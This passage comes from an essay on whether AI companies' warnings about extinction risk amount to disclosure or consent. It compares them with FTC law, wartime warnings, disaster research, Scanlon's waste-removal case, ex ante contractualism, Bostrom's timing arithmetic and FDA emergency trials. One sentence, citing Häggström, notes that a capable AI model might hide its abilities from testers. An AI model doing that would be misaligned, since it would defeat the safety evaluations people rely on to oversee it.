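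The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, had explained the idea of avoidable injury in a 1980 letter to two senators. It normally relies on customers to compare products and avoid bad ones. It intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that choice. In one example, a company's servicemen took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy something. The owners knew what was happening, but they had no decent way out, and more information would not have given them one.

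The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that people can always avoid an injury somehow, for example by hiring experts to test every product in advance or by suing for damages, but it adds that such steps may cost too much to be practicable for an individual. Similar reasoning seems to apply to someone who hears that she can avoid extinction by getting Congress to regulate AI. She can easily write to her representative, but almost no individual can get the law changed.

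Sometimes people know how to avoid an injury but not why they should bother. The FTC (1984) dealt with such a case involving International Harvester's tractors. If the fuel cap came off while a tractor was hot or running, petrol could spray up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The fires severely burned some operators and killed at least one. The company had told farmers not to open the cap on a hot engine, but for years it did not explain the danger. The Commission decided that farmers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because people who don't understand why a precaution matters may well not take it.

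So a warning needs both a reason and a remedy. The tractor owners had only the remedy, while the audience for the AI statements has a very serious reason for concern but no remedy that works for one person.

That would not make AI development unfair under the statute. Extinction would be a substantial injury, but the FTC does not concern itself with "merely speculative harms", and an AI company would say that extinction is one. A critic would reply that a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial. Anthropic would also find it awkward to dismiss the matter as speculation after Amodei's 25% estimate.

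The company would have a better defence under the last part of the test, since it could argue that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. If that argument succeeded, the practice would be lawful even though nobody could avoid the injury or had agreed to the risk.

### Warnings before an attack

The law of war requires attackers to warn people who cannot stop the attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A United Nations fact-finding mission on the Gaza conflict of 2008–09, led by Richard Goldstone, interpreted "effective" to mean that civilians should be able to understand the warning, believe it and have time to act. As far as possible, the warning should also tell them where to find safety. The mission criticised some Israeli leaflets and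 telephone messages on these grounds, and Israel rejected its conclusions. Civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection even if the warning was effective, whether they are too ill to move, have nowhere to go or refuse to leave. The attacker must still avoid targeting them, take precautions to spare them and count their likely deaths when judging whether the attack is proportionate. They lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

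### What people need from a warning

The disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They concluded that a good message covers the hazard, the place, the time, the source of the warning and what people should do. A flood warning on this model would tell residents that a dam is failing, how deep the water will be, which streets it will reach and when, who is warning them, and which hill to climb.

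Mileti and Sorensen also concluded that, contrary to common belief, people seldom panic when warned, and officials are usually wrong to keep messages very short for fear of confusing them. Before acting, people have to understand the message, believe it and decide that it applies to them. They typically check with neighbours or look for a second source, and a message with gaps gives them more to check.

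Later work has mostly supported the emphasis on telling people what to do. Michele Wood, Mileti and colleagues, in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012), analysed a representative survey of American households. Households that had received more information about preparing, or had seen other people prepare, had prepared more themselves. The researchers recommended that officials spend less effort describing risks and more explaining precautions. Surveys like this can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who are already preparing may notice and remember more advice.

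*Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* (2016), by Hamilton Bean and colleagues, tested warnings of an unfamiliar danger, a nuclear explosion. People in interviews and focus groups were shown mock phone alerts. Many found the shortest messages confusing and frightening, and wanted to know more about what had happened and what they should do.

Two years later, on 13 January 2018, Hawaii unintentionally ran a version of the test when the state sent a false phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and told people to seek shelter immediately. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted Twitter posts from those 38 minutes and the 38 that followed. In the early posts, people were largely trying to make sense of the alert, checking it and passing it on. In the later ones, people complained that they had not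 known how to act and expressed distrust of the authorities. An instruction to seek shelter is little help to someone who doesn't know what would shelter them from a missile. Twitter users are not a representative sample of Hawaii's population, so the study can show what kinds of reaction occurred but not how common they were.

Experiments on health messages can test more directly whether fear leads people to act when they aren't offered a remedy. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. Some booklets also contained a map showing where to get an injection and asked the student to plan a time to go. Among students who received frightening booklets, about 28% of those also given the map and the request to plan got the injection, compared with about 3% of those given neither.

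Reviews of the many later experiments disagree about how far this generalises. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) found only six that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it and measured what people then did. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if people had an effective response. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled a much larger set, including studies that measured only attitudes or intentions, and found that frightening messages had some effect without advice and more with it. Frightening people without giving them advice may therefore change what they think or intend, but there is less reason to expect it to change what they do.

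### The 2023 statement as a warning

The Center for AI Safety did not write its 22-word statement as an emergency alert, but comparing it with the five items on Mileti and Sorensen's list still shows what a member of the public could have learned from it.

The statement identifies the hazard, at least in outline, as extinction caused by AI. It doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, which many people find the hardest part to believe. Most readers in 2023 had met AI as a program that wrote emails, so they needed that explanation more than a resident below a dam needs to be told how a flood could kill them.

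A warning of AI extinction risk need not list the places in danger, because extinction would happen everywhere. People can use the list of streets in a flood warning to decide whether to leave or stay at home. From a list of places in an extinction warning, they would learn only that they had nowhere to go.

The statement gives no date for the danger. Someone who expects it within three years might make very different plans from someone who expects it in sixty, and the statement is consistent with both expectations. The signatories could not have agreed on a date, and a false one would have been worse than none, but scientists can give a useful time range for an uncertain event. In 1985 the United States Geological Survey predicted a moderate earthquake near Parkfield, California, probably before 1993, and officials sent local households advice on how to prepare. The earthquake came in 2004,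 eleven years late, but households had known what period to prepare for, and advice such as securing bookcases still applied.

The source is the best part of the warning. The signatories include academic scientists as well as company heads, which is valuable because people trust different authorities. Some of the signatories are also building the hazard, a situation disaster researchers rarely have to deal with. Readers could reasonably find them more believable for that, since people seldom invent faults in their own products, but could just as reasonably suspect a sales pitch.

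The advice that reducing the risk "should be a global priority" is meant for the people who set global priorities. It gives a minister a rough idea of where to rank AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but a bus driver learns from it only that other people should act.

In a longer statement, the signatories could have explained the mechanism, given their separate estimates of the odds and the date, and named the laws they wanted. Readers would then have been much better informed, and perhaps better able to judge their politicians. But even an ideal statement could not have given individuals a way to protect themselves, because none exists.

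### Disclosure or only an announcement

Although the AI warnings made nobody safe, they may still count as disclosure if they are relevant to a decision their audience has to make.

Medicine supplies a good argument that a warning can be worth giving even when it leaves no safe course of action. Doctors tell patients when they have an incurable illness, and few people would now call that pointless. The patient may want to make a will, see a brother again or give up a job. People may also feel that they have a right to know such a fact about their own lives, whether or not they have any use for it, and that anyone who keeps it from them is treating them like children.

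Someone who takes the AI warnings seriously also has decisions of this kind to make. A 30-year-old woman who puts the chance of human extinction before her retirement at one in five has some reason to save a little less for old age. She might think differently about having children, or about spending ten years training for a profession. None of these choices reduces the risk, but the warning is relevant to all of them. She can also vote and campaign about the danger, which she couldn't sensibly do if nobody had mentioned it.

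The medical comparison can also count against the companies. A patient usually gets a diagnosis, some idea of how long they have, and a chance to ask questions. The 2023 statement is closer to a letter telling every patient in the country that illness can be fatal. The thirty-year-old can't adjust her pension to a risk stated without a probability or a date, and when she looks for figures, she finds estimates that the people who made them call guesses.

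A doctor can also ask first how much a patient wants to know. When no treatment could slow Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, most people at risk chose not to take the genetic test for it. A public warning reaches people who would rather not know, and some of them will lie awake worrying about something they can't affect. The warning harms them, but that would be a poor reason to keep everyone else uninformed.

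The more serious objection is that a doctor did not cause the illness. If a man poisons a well and then tells the village that the water may kill them and that there is no other water, his warning has some value, because they can say goodbye to each other and come after him. He is also more honest than a poisoner who keeps quiet. But nobody would say he had disclosed a risk to people who could choose whether to take it, because he had already made that choice for them.

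An AI company would object that it has not poisoned anything yet. The danger lies mostly in systems that don't exist, so the warning has come in time to affect the decision whether to build them. This is a fair reply, so the warning is a disclosure to anyone with a share in that decision, such as a legislator who can vote on a bill or an engineer who can refuse to work on a system. The warning is clearly relevant to them, even if it leaves out much that they need to know.

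For almost everyone else, whether a warning counts as a disclosure or an announcement depends on the decision in question. The same sentence can be a thin disclosure to the thirty-year-old for decisions about her pension and her vote, but only an announcement about whether to run the risk. An honest company could disclose much more for her own decisions by publishing its estimates, its reasons and its safety test results. For the warning to be a disclosure about running the risk as well, the company would have to give the public some say in whether it goes ahead.

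## Hazardous waste moved through a town: what a warning does for those who impose a risk

Public authorities often expose people to risks without asking each of them first, and many of those risks seem justified. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), Scanlon invented a case to work out how much a warning adds to the justification. He returned to it in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

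A town's officials must deal with hazardous waste in an old illegal dump near people's houses. If they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply. If they dig it up and move it somewhere safer, some chemicals will escape into the air and damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who are outdoors nearby. People who stay indoors and away from the site will be safe. The officials take great care and warn the town by mail, broadcast and sound truck, but a few people still get hurt. One man misses the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them, doesn't take them seriously, and climbs the fence to see how the work is done.

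Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect, so neither victim has a complaint, but the reasons seem to differ. The man has none because there is a limit to what the officials must spend on reaching every resident, while the woman seems to have none because she brought the injury on herself.

### Two explanations of why the woman cannot complain

The first explanation, which Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, is that the woman gave up her complaint by climbing the fence, because she knowingly passed up the chance to avoid the harm. This is the moral idea behind the volenti maxim, and it applies whether or not she was foolish. Scanlon imagines another woman who carefully weighs the danger and decides to work outside anyway, because she has a cherished project there and perhaps not many years left to finish it. Her decision may be sensible, but on the forfeiture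 view she can't complain either.

Scanlon rejects this view, though he finds it tempting. His own account starts from people's reasons for wanting a choice. A diner usually wants to order for herself because she is then likely to get something she enjoys. If she is drunk, or knows nothing about the cuisine, she may do better to let a friend order. So the value of a choice depends on the conditions in which a person makes it. People can reasonably demand that institutions give them choices under decent conditions, and once they have had that, they may have no complaint about the result.

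Nobody wants an opportunity to breathe toxic dust, so in the waste case having a choice is valuable only because it makes injury less likely. A warning is one more safety measure, like a fence. The woman has no complaint because the officials had put her in a good position to stay safe, not because she chose to climb the fence.

To support this, Scanlon describes a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his garden when the trucks go by. He never decided to run a risk, but Scanlon thinks he has no more of a complaint than the woman. Scanlon also points out that people know they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see which option is better, so they can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes. They have no claim to that protection under the forfeiture view.

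### What has to come before the warning

On Scanlon's account the officials can't rely on the warning alone. Before it counts in their favour, they must have:

- a good reason to move the waste, which here is that leaving it would be worse;
- a new site far from where people normally go;
- high fences around both sites, with large signs;
- wetted waste, covered trucks and a time of day when few people are about;
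- a serious effort to reach everyone, especially people who know they are sensitive;
- a safe course for people to take once warned, which here is staying indoors.

People tend to remember the woman's climb and overlook most of this list, including the fences and trucks. But officials who left the trucks uncovered could hardly defend themselves by saying they had put up signs.

The public statements about AI extinction risk correspond to the sound trucks that told residents to stay indoors. A company that relies on those statements still has to show that it had good reason to create the danger and took proper precautions. It also has to address the fact that it can offer the public no comparable way to protect themselves.

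### A warning that makes someone less safe

Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* turns the case into a choice between two information campaigns. Under the first, every resident gets a standard warning. The walker reads it and stays in, but it makes the curious woman want to see the site, so she goes there and develops severe, incurable emphysema. Under the second, the officials pay for vivid pictures of what the chemicals do. The pictures keep the woman at home but leave less money for distribution, so the warning never reaches the walker, who becomes just as ill. The officials can predict that each campaign will have one victim, but not who it will be.

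Most people would choose the first campaign, because the woman, unlike the walker, could have avoided her injury. Voorhoeve agrees with them but thinks Scanlon cannot explain why. If a warning is valuable only because it makes harm less likely, it had no value for the woman, who would have been better off without it. In his 1998 book, Scanlon answers that the warning's value depends on whether people in general have reason to want it. Voorhoeve responds that governments routinely study how people react to different warnings, so officials who can predict that a leaflet will lead someone to climb the fence shouldn't count it as a benefit to that person. Williams (2006) had already raised a similar difficulty in *Liberty, Liability, and Contractualism*, a chapter on who should bear the burdens when people exercise their liberties.

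Voorhoeve also rejects the forfeiture view. He adds a policy under which the officials cover the excavation, so that anyone outdoors gets only an unpleasant cough for a week. The woman stays at home because there is nothing to see. But the cover is expensive and leaves less money for the warning, which doesn't reach the walker, and he gets the cough. The forfeiture view favours the uncovered excavation with the standard warning, because the woman could not complain about her emphysema, whereas the walker could complain about his cough. Voorhoeve thinks the officials should obviously use the cover.

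Voorhoeve proposes to judge a person's situation by the opportunities she has and how likely she is to use them well, but only if she is informed and able to choose. If she could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the harm, he looks only at what happens to her. His view gives the officials some credit for warning the curious woman, but less than they would get for reducing the danger.

### A town where nobody can leave or shelter

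Suppose the chemicals get into every building and the only road out of town is closed. Moving the waste now carries a 1% chance of killing all the residents, whatever they do. The officials send out the same honest leaflets as before.

Part of the officials' justification still holds. They have a good reason to move the waste if leaving it in the ground would be even more dangerous, and they can still wet it down and cover the trucks. Other precautions, such as moving the waste at night, become useless because people will breathe the same air in bed. The officials will also find it harder to defend a limit on expense. That limit excused them from searching for one last uninformed walker, but here more money might reduce a danger to the whole town.

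The warning no longer makes injury less likely, which is what made it valuable on Scanlon's account. It has no value on the forfeiture view either, because no resident passes up a safer option. On Voorhoeve's view, every resident is in the walker's position, except that the residents all know what is coming. Like the notice on the rotten footbridge, the leaflets can be completely accurate without protecting anyone.

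A resident who fully understands the leaflet and goes calmly about her day has not necessarily accepted the risk. In *Responsibility and the value of choice*, a later restatement of his position, Scanlon resists the idea that voluntariness is simply a matter of what a person knew and intended. The resident's conditions are as bad as those of a neighbour who threw the leaflet away.

The leaflets could still be useful in another way if they arrived early enough. A retired engineer might know how to seal the dump where it is, or the residents might vote the officials out. Secrecy would prevent both. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though their report called for further work. The project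 went ahead with its test in July 1945, and nobody outside it could question the calculation. A public warning would have let other physicists check it, even though people could not have escaped the danger.

The AI companies are in a weaker position than the officials in one important respect, because the officials did not create the waste and doing nothing about it is dangerous. To borrow their argument, a company would have to show that leaving advanced AI unbuilt is also dangerous, and rely almost entirely on its precautions. Häggström doubts that the main precaution, testing models for dangerous abilities before release, can be relied on that heavily. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable enough model might hide its abilities from the testers.

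### Justifying a risk by each person's interests

Another defence of imposing risk, which requires no warning, holds that a risk can be permissible if running it was in each person's interest beforehand, even if nobody consented and some people die. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) developed this defence within contractualism, the kind of moral theory Scanlon holds, on which an act is right if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject.

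Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's main example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before criticising his view. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will probably die. If the authorities judge by the outcomes, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so they should choose the first vaccine, but Frick would choose the second.

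He asks what the authorities would do if they had only one child, Ann, to think about. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10 to her, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives her 8. The second has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. As Rüger puts it, the authorities could tell each of them, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest."

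James (2012) reaches a similar position in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* by considering public policy. If officials had to satisfy everyone who ends up injured, they would struggle to justify most policies, including ordinary traffic rules. He therefore recommends judging policies by what people could expect beforehand. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick's argument.

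This defence offers a reason to each exposed person separately, rather than only showing that the total benefits exceed the total harms. If it works, it removes their complaint even if they did not consent. But James does not treat a good gamble as sufficient, because someone might also have a reasonable complaint about the kind of risk involved. He considers a lottery that forces a few people into medical experiments that would save millions, and allows that their interest in controlling their own bodies might rule it out.

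### Hypothetical consent

People sometimes call reasoning like Frick's hypothetical consent, meaning that Ann would have agreed if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Ann would have been sensible to agree, which may be a good reason to vaccinate her, but only because the vaccine was good for her, and calling it consent adds nothing to that reason.

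The description also hides the possibility that she would have refused. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick considers how someone who harms a person without permission might offer to pay whatever that person would have accepted beforehand. He says the best way to discover the figure is to hold the negotiation, because any other method would be highly inaccurate. A company that says the public would have agreed to the risk from AI is likewise guessing the result of a negotiation it never held. Its guess is harder to excuse than a doctor's guess about an unconscious patient, because most of the public could answer if asked.

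### Objections to judging the risk beforehand

Rüger argues against Frick's view with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or the heavy ones. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the heavy boxes, flying splinters will permanently disfigure the 25 people inside and reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, she should save Zeta, since death is far worse than disfigurement.

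Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of being unharmed and can expect about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage can expect about 9.52. Under Frick's test, the bystander should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what is right.

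This objection is less damaging for extinction, which has no hidden minority of victims, than for a smaller disaster that kills some people to benefit the rest. For extinction, it matters more that the test is applied to one person at a time. Ann's expected value is 9.99 whether the vaccine fails independently for one child in a thousand or has a 0.1% chance of killing all million children together. Many people would think the second vaccine much worse, because everyone Ann might have grown up with would die too. Anyone who wants the test to reflect this has to count what Ann cares about besides her own survival.

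Judging the risk beforehand may also leave victims with too little compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach cannot explain why people injured by a justified risk should be compensated. If taking the risk was in their interest, it is unclear what anyone owes them when they are harmed. Suikkanen proposes a middle position that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

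### The test in numbers

For one person, the test can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a project kills her, *V₀* the value of her remaining life without the project, and *V₁* its value if the project succeeds. Death counts as zero. The gamble is in her interest if:

(1 − *p*) × *V₁* > *V₀*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *V₀* / *V₁*

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and AI medicine would raise that to 60 but has a 1% chance of killing her. With the medicine she can expect 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 years, so the gamble is clearly good for her. It stays good for her until the risk reaches one in three.

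In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He assumes that such an AI could cure ageing, leaving everyone with the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. On those figures, building it immediately would raise life expectancy compared with never building it, if the risk of everyone dying were below about 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky heart surgery, because everyone alive will die without treatment.

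The result depends on how long a person expects to live and on what she thinks AI will achieve. The table applies the formula to three people, first with a gain of five years and then with Bostrom's figure of 1,400. The years each person has left are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Age | Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if AI adds 5 years | Highest acceptable risk if AI gives 1,400 years |
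|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 7.7% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 14.3% | 97.9% |
| 80 | 8 | 38.5% | 99.4% |

Suppose an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old each expect AI to add five years to their lives if it doesn't cause extinction. At a 25% risk of extinction, the 80-year-old should accept the risk because his expected remaining life rises from 8 years to 9.75, but the 20-year-old should refuse it because hers falls from 60 years to 48.75. Both should accept if they believe the 1,400-year figure.

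The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting, which divides the generations further. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly live through those ten years, so waiting raises her chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits from 90% to about 97%. For an 85-year-old with a one-in-three chance of living that long, waiting lowers it from 90% to about 33%. Bostrom models delays like this and finds that waiting is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high, though usually for no more than a few years.

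People also hope for different things. A man with a painful disease may think a cure is worth a large risk even if it adds no years to his life. Bostrom's general formula allows for this by weighting each year by its quality. If AI made life twice as good without lengthening it, the limit on acceptable risk would be 50%. A farmer who mostly wants her grandchildren to inherit the farm gains little from another thousand years of life, and extinction would destroy what she cares about most, so a formula based only on her own years will overstate the risk she would accept.

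In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive. He says in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered, but thinks it could be one component of a better view. Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

Even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, his comparison with surgery leaves out consent. An 80-year-old can have a dangerous heart operation while his granddaughter declines one, but everyone faces the risk from AI together. The simplest version of the argument from individual interests requires that every person's prospects improve, and the table shows that a 20-year-old's may not. When interests conflict, Frick would satisfy the strongest individual claim. At a 25% risk with a five-year gain, the 20-year-old stands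 to lose 11.25 expected years, whereas the 80-year-old stands to gain only 1.75, so the 20-year-old's claim would prevail.

In the vaccine case, the authorities know the odds and everyone can accept them. With AI, the exposed person may reject both the company's estimate of the risk and its account of the benefits. A company using its own figures can therefore tell her only that the gamble is in her interest if those figures are right.

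### Thirty-five releases

A single release may pass the test even if a long series of releases fails it. At the 2% risk per release in Häggström's example, the total risk is about 18% after ten independent releases, 33% after twenty and 51% after thirty-five.

Suppose a woman would accept a total risk of up to 20% for everything AI might bring, and each release carries a 2% risk. She could accept eleven releases, but a twelfth would take the total to about 21.5%. By the time the twelfth arrives, she has already survived the first eleven, and a company can truthfully tell her that the new model adds only a 2% risk. Companies that ask about one release at a time could therefore get her to agree to each step of a series she would have refused at the start.

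She can partly protect herself by asking what the new release adds. She already has the benefits of earlier systems, so the twelfth system has to make her life at least 2.04% better to be worth a 2% chance of losing it. If the first few systems have already supplied most of the new medicine, later ones may not improve her life that much.

But the formula can also justify the whole series. If every release made life 3% better, thirty-five of them would make it about 2.8 times as good. Multiplying that by a 49% chance of survival gives roughly 1.4 times the value of her present life, so the formula implies she should accept the series even though it will more likely than not kill her. Many people would refuse to risk death on a coin toss for a life nearly three times as good. A defender of the test can account for this by giving further benefits less weight as life gets better, and Bostrom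 uses models of this kind. But then the answer depends on each person's attitude to risk, which a company can't learn without asking.

The 51% figure also depends on the releases being independent. If the danger comes from a hidden flaw that they might all share, surviving the early releases is some evidence that the flaw isn't there, and the total risk grows more slowly. If later systems are more powerful and harder to control, the total risk grows faster.

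Someone has to be able to see the total risk. James points out that a driver may reasonably ignore the tiny chance of killing someone on a trip to the shop, while a regulator who sees thousands of such trips may not. A 2% risk of extinction is far too large for any company to ignore, but each company decides only about its own next model, not about all thirty-five.

### The fear that an announced risk causes

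The calculations so far count only deaths and benefits. Chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* adds the fear people feel when they know about a risk. Nozick describes a man who hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke his arm and won $2,000 in compensation. The man may well think that person was lucky. But suppose a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises him $2,000 if it happens. The man will spend the month afraid, and if the stranger never touches him, he will get no money for that fear.

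Nozick uses this to explain why a society should prohibit some harmful acts instead of allowing them if the victims receive compensation. Even if attackers paid their victims for the fear as well as the injury, nobody would pay the other people who were afraid but never attacked. He considers someone who announces an act and offers to compensate everyone the announcement frightens, but almost nobody could afford to do this. Some people would also worry that they had missed an announcement.

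People can fear a risk even when they expect to gain overall. Nozick's man might be nervous even if the stranger offered him $500 more than enough to make up for the injury, because people fear the broken arm itself and not the balance of gains and losses. Someone could likewise accept Bostrom's arithmetic, want the project to go ahead and still fear it. The formula could count that fear as a loss. If dread made each of the next ten years 5% worse, she would lose the equivalent of half a year, even if AI never harmed anyone. That is trivial beside 1,400 years, but it is a tenth of a five-year gain.

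Nozick's argument does not show that the companies should stop frightening people. It concerns acts that a society permits, and he doubts that keeping quiet about them would help. If attackers bribed their victims to say nothing, people would still know they lived under a system that allowed attacks, and they would be less able to judge their odds of being attacked. An AI company that kept building but stopped warning people might spare some of them worry, but only by keeping them ignorant of a risk it was still imposing on them.

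Nozick admits that his argument would be less deep if people who grew up with such dangers could learn to tolerate them. Perhaps the public will get used to hearing about extinction, as many people got used to nuclear weapons. That would reduce the fear without reducing the danger. He also notes that the problem does not arise under a system that requires prior consent, because a man who doesn't want his arm broken can say no. Individual vetoes are unworkable for a risk everyone must share, so AI companies cannot remove the fear that way.

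## Emergency medical trials: public notice where consent cannot be obtained

American researchers may sometimes test a treatment on people who have not agreed to take part. A patient bleeding to death in an ambulance can't give informed consent, and treatment for such patients would hardly improve if nobody could study them. In 1996 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a rule for these trials. Among other things, it requires researchers to tell the surrounding community about a trial before it starts. AI companies have also told the public about a danger without getting anyone's consent, so the rule is a useful guide to what else they might owe the people they expose to it.

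### What the rule requires

Under section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*), an institutional review board decides whether an emergency trial may proceed without informed consent. The board, a committee that vets research on human beings, must find that the trial meets every condition in the rule, and a licensed physician with no other part in the trial must agree.

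The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, and the available treatments must be "unproven or unsatisfactory". A researcher testing an eczema cream can't use the rule, even if volunteers are hard to recruit.

Taking part must also offer the prospect of direct benefit to the patients themselves, not only to future patients. Animal studies and other early research must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable given how ill the patients are and what doctors know about the standard and experimental treatments.

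The rule requires that consent be unfeasible. This is met only if the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, treatment has to start before researchers could get consent from someone legally authorised to decide for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify in advance who is likely to need the treatment. If those people could be identified, researchers could ask them while they were well. The rule also requires that the trial could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

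Even then, researchers must work out how long they have before treatment would come too late, and commit to using that time to look for a representative and ask for consent. If they can't find one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether he or she objects. As soon as feasible, someone must tell the patient or the family about the trial and explain that the patient can leave it without penalty.

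Before the trial begins, representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come must also be asked for their views (consultation), and the public must be told about the plans, risks and expected benefits (disclosure). An independent committee must monitor the data while the trial is running. Afterwards, the researchers must publish the results and describe who took part.

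The rule lists consultation and disclosure among its "additional protections" and does not describe either as consent. The FDA explained its reasoning in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), where it responded to about 90 public comments. Sixteen opposed the rule, and some complained that a person who objected to such research would have no way to avoid it. The FDA replied that people who cannot choose for themselves are entitled to extra protection and that the rule provides it, but did not claim that a community had agreed to a trial by hearing about it.

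The FDA also said it would not consider waiving consent where, "if consent were requested, it would be refused". The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans, had pointed out that some communities distrust medical research and would refuse more often, so a waiver would enrol more of their members against their will. The Service suggested that researchers consider going elsewhere if such a community did not agree to host the trial. The FDA accepted the distinction between people whom researchers cannot reach and people who would refuse. To protect those who would refuse, it relied on consultation and the family's chance to object.

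### The PolyHeme trial

The most disputed trial under the rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. Ambulances don't normally carry blood, so paramedics give saline (salt water), which replaces lost fluid but doesn't carry oxygen. PolyHeme contains human haemoglobin, the substance in red blood cells that carries oxygen. It suits every blood type and keeps for more than a year. According to Northfield Laboratories (2006), the FDA authorised the trial in March 2003 and 32 hospital review boards eventually approved it.

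The trial's final report is *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009). Researchers randomly assigned injured people with dangerously low blood pressure to receive either saline or PolyHeme at the scene. In hospital, the saline group could receive blood. The PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours after the injury, or up to six units, before doctors gave them blood.

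Each centre had to publicise the trial locally. Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients* describes information sessions and other educational efforts, with instructions on how residents could opt out. The hospital in Richmond, Virginia, held public meetings before its review board gave final approval. It also planned to offer bracelets showing that the wearer did not want PolyHeme, according to VCU News (2004).

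The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 urban trauma centres. Duke Health counts 32 sites, perhaps because some approved hospitals never enrolled anyone. The group sizes below come from Duke Health and the percentages from Moore and colleagues.

| | PolyHeme | Saline, then blood if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 350 | 364 |
| Dead by day 30 | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Dead by day 30, counting only patients treated according to the protocol | 11.1% | 9.3% |
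| Multiple organ failure | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Serious adverse events | 40% | 35% |
| Heart attacks reported by investigators | 3% | 1% |

The first pair of death rates amounts to about 47 deaths against 35. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. But *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023) records that the trial also failed to rule out that PolyHeme was worse than standard care by more than an agreed margin. An expert committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received found no discernible difference in heart attacks. Moore and colleagues concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when patients needed blood and none was available. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009, and Northfield went bankrupt.

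### Patients who could have had blood

In an open letter that Senator Charles Grassley (2006) forwarded to the FDA, the ethicists Ken Kipnis and Nancy King and the anaesthesiologist Robert Nelson objected to the hospital phase. They supported research under the emergency rule and accepted the ambulance phase, because saline cannot correct severe blood loss, no blood was available there, and the patient could not consent. Once the patient reached a hospital, however, blood was available. They argued that the waiver should end then, and that doctors should have to get consent before withholding blood.

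Most of the experiment took place in the hospital. The median journey there took 26 minutes, so a typical patient could spend more than 11 hours on PolyHeme in a hospital where blood was available. Staff would try to get consent for this phase, but participation continued by default unless someone formally withdrew the patient.

The three critics wondered why a trial in American cities needed a 12-hour phase at all, and noted that it resembled the delay before wounded soldiers reach a field hospital. If that explained the design, civilians would be taking on any extra risk for the benefit of soldiers overseas. The critics thought the army's need was real but that it could not justify using civilians who hadn't agreed.

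Northfield Laboratories replied that donated blood might not be the best treatment in the first hours. Research had linked early transfusions to multiple organ failure, and PolyHeme might avoid this problem, so patients could also benefit from it in hospital. The company also cited its safeguards. The monitoring committee had reviewed data from the first 500 patients and recommended finishing the trial. Staff were to try to contact a patient's family at least every 30 minutes for the first two hours, then hourly until 12 hours after the injury, and less often for the rest of the month.

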